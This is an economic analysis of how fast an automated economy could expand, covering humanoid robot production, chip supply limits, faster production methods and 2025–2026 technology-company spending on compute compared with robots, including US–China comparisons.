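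Binder finds the simulation broadly similar to these estimates, but the simulation counts all the robots in use, while the estimates are for yearly production. If production started at 200,000 a year when demand surged, grew steadily to the estimated level after three years and continued at the same pace for a fourth, manufacturers would have made 4 to 8 million humanoids in the clearly achievable case and 13 to 28 million in the plausible one. Actual totals would be lower, since companies would spend much of the first year building factories. The simulation's 20 million is therefore possible but ambitious.

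Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help make other robots and assume that people run the factories, so their figures are too low for a fully automated economy, especially in later years. The buildout also would not need to rely on humanoids. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and a self-driving excavator or crane could do work that would otherwise take several humanoids.

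Magnets are a smaller concern. According to Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, 10 million humanoids would require about 12 percent of the existing supply of heavy rare earths and about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024. World supply could support production at this level for a few years, but export restrictions could still leave manufacturers in some countries short.

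Morgan Stanley forecasts far fewer robots than Binder's model does, with 13 million humanoids in service by 2035 and a billion by mid-century, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The bank also expects the price to fall from about $200,000 today to $50,000 by 2050, although Unitree already sells humanoids for much less than that. In Binder's model, the number of robots would pass 13 million within four years of full automation. The two forecasts are compatible if full automation arrives in the 2030s or if robots improve slowly before then.

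### Whether chips would hold back the buildout

A larger disagreement concerns advanced chips. In an online discussion of the series, one reader suggested that the difficulty of doubling cutting-edge chip production every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Chipmaking is very complex, and its equipment takes a long time to make. The reader still expected a fast industrial buildout, but thought the question deserved a separate analysis.

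Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Builders could also make up for long lead times by ordering more capacity in advance. If a chip factory takes two years to complete and the economy grows at 0.56 a year, demand triples before the factory opens, so it has to be three times as large as current demand requires. Because chipmaking is a small industry, tripling the investment in it would not slow the whole economy much.

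This works for an economy that has been growing rapidly for years. At the start of a buildout, nobody has placed those orders two years in advance, and extra money cannot finish a factory immediately. Binder acknowledged that the 71-industry simulation might miss a chip shortage because it groups chips with other products in a broader industry.

The severity of a shortage would depend mainly on how much computing each robot needs. At 1 PFLOP/s each, the 20 million robots in the simulation's fourth year would need about 670,000 eight-GPU servers, costing $280 billion with their data centers. Those servers would have about twice the computing power of all the world's AI hardware, based on an upper estimate in the 2025 GATE paper, which is manageable given how fast the stock has been growing. At 10 PFLOP/s per robot, the cost rises to $2.8 trillion. At 100 PFLOP/s, it reaches $28 trillion, more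 than half the value of all US fixed assets, excluding compute for office work or research.

Binder agrees that growth would suffer if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing as the central estimate, but expects better software and chips to solve that problem soon. Another commenter said that the most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits that may be hard to expand quickly, while manufacturers could increase production of older chips more easily. If robots can run on older chips, a chip shortage would mainly affect leading AI data centers.

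The series also estimates how long each industry takes to produce enough of its own output to replace its capital. Compute takes about ten days and electric power about thirty. But the compute figure doesn't resolve the dispute, because it counts only the computing used to build data centers and so provides little evidence of how fast chip factories can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* itself names chips, along with robots and vehicles, as products that might limit growth more than energy does once power becomes cheap to expand.

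If chips did become the main limit, compute would regain its higher marginal return, and investors should put more money into it. That money would ease the shortage only if it went to chip factories and lithography machines, rather than to buying existing chips at higher prices. Those factories and machines would need construction workers, machine tools and power, so a chip shortage strengthens the case for early investment in the physical capital that serves compute.

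### Faster production methods

The growth rates so far assume that factories keep using 2017 methods, which suit expensive workers and cheap capital. Binder expects an automated economy to grow much faster by changing them. With around-the-clock operation and the fastest construction times builders have already achieved, today's methods give a growth rate of 0.68. The rate rises to 0.88 if factories also eliminate offices, parking, payroll departments and other things they need only because people work there.

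Three less certain changes raise the rate further, to about 1.3:

- Average factories could become nearly as productive as the best ones.
- Builders could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years does most of its work when it is a negligible part of the capital stock.
- Factories could use more robots and less specialized machinery, because robots and compute would replace a worker for about 8 percent of today's wage.

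The last change relaxes the assumption that each industry needs a fixed amount of labor, so it also raises the share of investment that should go to robots and compute. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of substitution. Estimates of that elasticity come from much smaller wage changes, so they are a weak guide to what would happen after wages fell by more than 90 percent.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. With free labor, today's US methods would allow less than half the growth rate that 1947 methods would, because companies have since replaced workers with machinery. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment may be a better investment than a modern one with five workers. Combining the best methods from different decades with the other changes could raise the growth rate to as much as 1.8 a year, though some of the historical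 comparisons are rough. Binder's central estimate for existing technology is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

Gains this large could make it worth waiting to build. In the seeding formula, with a seed of 5 percent of GDP, raising g from 0.55 to 1.1 cuts the doubling time from 6.4 to 3.8 years, so investors could spend about two and a half years redesigning production and still finish at the same time. The redesign needs no new science, but it needs an enormous amount of engineering. AI could provide that engineering, which is a reason to buy a lot of compute early. Some factories could still be built without delay and operate while engineers improve the next ones.

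Energy might also stop being the slowest part of the buildout. Binder designs a minimal solar power system that lasts only one year and consists mainly of thin plastic film, light cables and iron-air batteries. At 1,000 kilometers from its customers, it would take about ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. Energy output could double roughly every ten days to three weeks, counting the factories that make the parts and the time it takes to build them. Such a system may eventually be possible, but investors could not order it at the start because the design allows for decades of engineering progress and includes solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale.

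If energy were free but other technology stayed the same, the maximum growth rate in Binder's updated model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, so cheap power alone would not make the whole economy double in weeks. Machine tools and steel would limit growth instead, and those industries would need most of the additional investment.

### The years before full automation

The most important assumption in all these calculations is that robots and AI can do every necessary job from the first day. The four years to the first doubling of energy therefore start when full automation becomes possible, not now. Some delays would also lengthen the buildout, because investors need time to redirect their money and robots would still be learning to build factories. But companies will probably have shifted toward automation by then, which would shorten the buildout. Binder does not estimate which effect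 is larger.

If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from other tasks would let production grow twentyfold before labor ran short. In the simulation at central costs, energy output would grow twentyfold in about nine years at current factory hours, or six if factories ran around the clock. Machinery makers would run short of workers sooner, since their output has to grow much faster than energy output. The argument also depends on former office workers and drivers learning the remaining tasks quickly, which may be hard if those tasks are skilled repairs.

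If people still had to do half the tasks, production could only double before workers became the weak link that Jones and Tonetti describe. The dispute is mainly about how quickly machines will become able to do the last physical tasks, which cannot be determined from input-output tables.

For investors who don't know when the shift will happen, power plants and machine tools are safer investments than early robots, because they earn money with human workers and become much more valuable once robots can run the factories. A robot that cannot yet do the job earns little and may be obsolete when better ones arrive. Early investment could save time mainly by expanding energy and other heavy industries, so an economy can prepare for a fast buildout without buying millions of robots in advance.

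## Where the money goes in 2025 and 2026, and why it departs from the models

Large US technology companies are spending mostly on data centers, although power plants and machine tools may be the safest preparation for an automated economy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, compiled from company filings. Together, the five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter expected them to invest about $755 billion that year.

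Spending plans have grown since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts that every company except Oracle issued with its October results.

| Company | Invested in 2025 | Expected in June for 2026 | Expected in October for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $180 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
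| Meta | $72 billion | $135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | – |
| Total | $381 billion | $755 billion | $785–805 billion, with Oracle still at $65 billion |

The four companies that Fitzgerald covers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. All signs are that they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion. The table slightly exaggerates the growth from 2025 to 2026 because its 2025 column uses financial years for Microsoft and Oracle, which end in June and May respectively.

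About $800 billion would be 2.5 percent of US GDP, up from 1.2 percent in 2025. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. But the companies spend some of this money abroad and some on things other than compute. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* uses a narrower measure, US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking, which was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

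Even $800 billion is only about 14 percent of US private fixed investment, which includes housing, factories and all business equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule would give compute 70 percent. GATE's planner would have spent around $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than 60 times what the five companies invested.

### Spending on robots

Robots receive far less. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent, which brought the number in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values installations at a record $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. The five technology companies invested 23 times that total in 2025, and the ratio will probably be around 40 in 2026.

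Some of that gap exists because the robot figure excludes other physical automation, such as machine tools, conveyor systems and driverless vehicles, and the grippers, safety fencing and programming that a robot arm needs. But even if these extras tripled the cost of each robot, the total would be about $50 billion, an eighth of what the five companies invested in 2025.

The market for humanoid robots is tiny by comparison. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 in 2025, which would have cost about $400 million at Unitree's average price. Alphabet invests about $610 million, the size of Unitree's entire share sale, in little more than a day.

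Startups building AI models also attract much more money than robot makers. Investors put $300 billion into startups in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Four companies received $188 billion of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI develop AI models, while Waymo operates driverless cars and so counts as physical automation.

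The robot federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If growth is steady in between, the total for those four years will be about 2.9 million. If the stock of robots doubled every year, as in the simulations of a fully automated economy, it would grow by 5 million in the first year.

### The ratio of 150 to one

A reader commenting on another issue of a16z's *Charts of the Week* calculated a much larger imbalance, about 150 to one, by dividing the more than $600 billion that large cloud companies were spending on data centers by the $3.9 billion of construction spending on machinery factories. The newsletter itself does not make this comparison.

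The first figure covers everything the companies buy, including chips, in the United States and abroad, while the second covers only the construction of US factory buildings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Definitions of Construction* excludes most production machinery from construction spending, along with the racks and servers in data centers.

A fair comparison is between construction spending on data centers and on machinery factories. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* reports that US data center construction was running at $50.7 billion a year in April 2026, 13 times the figure for machinery factories. The ratio is about 11 using the $41.4 billion for August 2025 from Electrical Marketing's *Government Finally Releases Construction Data, But It Doesn’t Paint a Pretty Picture*.

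The ratio may have risen since April, because private office construction, which includes data centers in Census Bureau figures, has grown quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) puts that category at $146 billion a year. If all of it were data centers and spending on machinery factories hadn't changed, the ratio would be 37, so that is the most it could be without a fall in factory spending.

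The same release puts construction of all private factories at $167 billion a year, more than all private offices and data centers combined. So the $3.9 billion is evidence only that the United States invests very little in places that make machines, and machinery makers have to expand first and fastest in Binder's simulation. According to a16z's newsletter, US imports in all the major industrial categories have grown faster than the stock of equipment and buildings that could make the same goods at home.

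### What the spending implies about AI productivity

Companies would lose money on this much compute unless they expected it to become far more productive. Wachter and Wachter use that reasoning to infer how large an increase in productivity the companies must expect. Their model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, each with output

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is one third. Firms follow the usual user-cost rule, with a user cost of 40 cents per dollar for AI capital (a 15 percent required return plus 25 percent depreciation) and 12 cents for other capital.

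In this model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, firms want m times as much capital, and output eventually rises by the same factor. The value of m follows from four steps:

- The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. At 25 percent depreciation, that maintains a stock of $620 billion.
- If they expand the stock to 620m at once, the expansion costs 620(m − 1) billion dollars, plus $155 billion for that year's replacements.
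- Replacing worn-out equipment for another three years costs 3 × 155m billion.
- These costs must add up to the $2,452 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimate the companies will invest from 2024 to 2027, so m is about 2.7.

The factor stays at 2.7 using the October forecasts and $1.1 trillion for 2027. The starting assumptions affect it more. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, the factor would be 4.4. If compute lost a sixth of its value each year instead of a quarter, it would be 2.3.

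Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another increase of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They choose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, rather than deriving it from the investment data.

| Further increases by 2030 | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI sector's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
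| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP gains come on top of ordinary growth. If there are no further increases, AI investment settles at a little over half its 2026 level, even though AI has become 2.7 times as productive. A sharp fall in chip purchases could therefore mean that companies had finished expanding, rather than that the technology had failed.

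The factor of 2.7 describes what companies believe if they are investing rationally, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks that companies built in the late 1990s for demand that did not arrive. Rivalry could also inflate the estimate if each company invests as though it will win most of the market. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if none of its rivals would survive. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each company still needs a large rise in productivity to justify its spending.

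The model gives little information about robots because they have no clear place in it. Its non-AI sector combines factories, robots, houses and restaurants into one capital stock worth about $65 trillion. In the model, AI breakthroughs do not make that capital more productive, and the AI sector does not need anything the non-AI sector makes. If AI learned to control robots, the return on robots should jump, but in this model it would not change.

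The two sectors also don't compete for savings, because global investors supply any amount of capital to each at a fixed return. Scarce physical capital therefore cannot push down the return on compute. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that physical bottlenecks might stop AI-driven growth, but they model this only as a chance that productivity stops rising.

### Competition for power equipment and electricians

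Data centers and factories need many of the same inputs, including transformers, turbines, electricians and grid connections. The reader who calculated the 150-to-one ratio argued in a comment that data centers outbid factories for these inputs, so the AI boom may be slowing the industrial boom. The reader gave no data on prices or waiting times.

Data center owners can afford to bid high for scarce transformers. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the capital costs of a one-gigawatt data center come to about $7.6 billion a year. If the chips are installed but the power is a month late, the owner loses more than $600 million. The owner of a factory with cheaper equipment loses much less from the same delay, and so would offer less for the same transformer.

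At first sight, the Census Bureau's figures also support the argument.

| Private construction | September 2025 (yearly rate) | September 2026 (yearly rate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $204 billion | $167 billion | −18% |
| Offices, including data centers | $104 billion | $146 billion | +40% |
| Power | $153 billion | $172 billion | +12% |

The timing suggests that factory construction fell for some reason other than data centers taking its crews and equipment. By May 2026, factory construction had already fallen by $32 billion, while the office category had grown by only $11 billion. Over the next four months, office construction rose another 26 percent while factory construction fell just 2 percent. If data centers were the cause, most of the decline should have come in those four months.

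The economist Anirban Basu gives a simpler explanation in Construction Owners' *Construction spending stalls despite data center growth*. Large chip factories subsidized under the CHIPS Act, a US law supporting domestic chipmaking, were nearing completion. Spending on computer and electronics factories had fallen almost 40 percent in 18 months, so much of the decline was in physical capital that serves compute.

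Competition for inputs could still be delaying factories that nobody has started yet, which would not show up in these figures until later. Data centers themselves show signs of bottlenecks. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate suggesting that US corporate equipment investment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI. That estimate is consistent with AI crowding out other investment, but also with weak demand for other equipment.

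Investment in AI compute shows no sign so far of crowding out robot purchases. US factories installed 12 percent more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, the third-highest annual total on record. But robots need much less new power than data centers, so these figures are weak evidence of whether new factories can get grid connections.

There is also some evidence that the boom is expanding supply. Private power construction, which includes power plants, transmission lines and pipelines, grew 12 percent in a year. Arkolith's *Data Centers Become the June Construction Bright Spot* notes that data centers' demand for power equipment is reflected in the earnings of Caterpillar, the machinery maker. Another reader of a16z's newsletter reported that Chinese officials were using demand from AI servers as a reason to expand domestic production of capacitors, inductors and magnets, which robots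 also need.

Long contracts give suppliers a reason to build more capacity. The five technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Some of those commitments last for decades.

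A new power plant does not help factories if data centers use all its electricity. Factories would benefit for longer from more capacity to make turbines and transformers, and from more trained electricians. The data center boom probably delays some factories now while making a larger buildout easier later, but there is little direct evidence on the size of either effect.

Data centers could also hold back physical automation by raising the cost of financing. Wachter and Wachter estimate that if AI came to dominate the economy, the interest rate on safe loans would rise by about half a percentage point. For a machine that loses 10 percent of its value a year, that would raise the annual user cost only from 15 to 15.5 cents per dollar of its value. But the extra return that shareholders demand for risk would rise by about 3 percentage points. A robot maker that depends on shareholders could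 therefore face considerably higher financing costs, while those of a power company with steady income would barely change.

### The United States and China

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than nine times as many as the United States, which installed almost 38,500. Installations in China grew by 20 percent and now account for 59 percent of the world total. The United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market.

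China's much larger manufacturing sector accounts for part of the difference. More significantly, many of China's robots go to the metal and machinery industries, which an automated economy would have to expand most. Those industries installed 78,700 robots, 44 percent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is twice as many as all US industries combined.

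The robot federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. China's latest five-year plan directs AI research toward physical uses and makes robots one of the drivers of growth. The federation also expects an aging population and labor shortages to keep demand high. As a trade body for robot makers, it has some interest in praising government support, but the growth of China's own suppliers is consistent with its account. They sold 195,000 robots in China in 2025. That was 55 percent of the total, down from 57 percent in 2024 because foreign suppliers' sales grew even faster.

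The United States has the advantage in compute. Wachter and Wachter find that the five US companies account for the vast majority of AI infrastructure spending. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

At the worldwide average price, the robots installed in 2025 would have cost about $1.2 billion in the United States and about $11 billion in China. China is therefore much further ahead in physical automation. But the US companies invested $381 billion, so even China's spending on industrial robots is small next to American spending on compute. China's spending also doesn't look like the start of an explosive buildout, since the federation expects its market to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

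Poor access to AI chips makes robots a relatively more attractive investment, but it cannot have been the original reason for China's robotics strategy, which China adopted years before the current AI boom. China's example shows that a government can push investment toward physical automation for a decade without waiting for human-level AI.

### Why firms may not follow a planner's split

Doubts about what robots can do are the most convincing explanation for the low spending on them. Factories buy very few humanoids even at today's low prices. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* says humanoids are under pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces. Conventional robots, whose abilities buyers know well, sell in far larger numbers.

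A social planner with the same doubts would also hold back. Firms may run too few early trials because others benefit from the data, as Farboodi and colleagues' model implies. But a few thousand extra robots could largely fix that for a tiny fraction of the money going to compute.

Customers capture much of the gain from AI models too. Epoch AI calculates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A planner would count those savings as a benefit, but AI companies lose revenue from them. There is only weak evidence that this holds back purchases of compute. Spending has doubled in a year despite the falling prices, and reducing the incentive for research in GATE hardly changed early investment. The owner of a chip can rent it out and keep the money, which is much harder to do with the knowledge gained from research or a robot trial.

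Short chip lives affect how much companies must spend, but do little to explain why firms spend differently from a planner, who would have to replace the same chips. Alphabet says about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went to data centers, with expected lives of seven to 40 years.

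Replacement is a smaller part of current spending than these asset lives might suggest. Wachter and Wachter's starting stock and 25 percent depreciation rate imply that the five companies had about $900 billion of capital at the beginning of 2026. Replacing a quarter of that costs about $220 billion, leaving more than $550 billion of the year's spending for expansion. By the end of the year they would own roughly $1.5 trillion, or about 2 percent of the value of other US capital. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, compute at that percentage still earns more than physical capital even after AI capital has grown a hundredfold, so a preference for compute is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

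Rivalry is a more plausible reason for firms to buy more compute than a planner with the same doubts about AI would. Over the past 12 months, the combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Meta says its Muse AI models now use a lot of compute but should become profitable once efficiency improves more than tenfold and revenue grows further. Companies that feared losing the market to a competitor might well accept such a long wait for profits.

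In the 2025 article *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the investor dcahn argued that fear of missing out was driving AI companies to invest, and that only human-level AI could justify their plans. dcahn also claimed that progress in AI models had slowed, which later models have disproved. The article's point about depreciation has held up better, namely that chips stockpiled in case they become valuable might be obsolete by then.

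But strong demand alone could explain the same spending. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for 2027 rely partly on orders that customers have already placed, including commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent a year in both 2027 and 2028. If current rents for the newest chips last, their owners will recover what they paid in a year or two. Rivalry probably adds to investment, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

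Amazon is the closest example of a single investor choosing between the two kinds of capital. It runs both data centers and warehouses, and it lists robotics among its main opportunities. It still put about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment into its cloud business. The remainder covered robots, warehouses, satellites and everything else the company builds.
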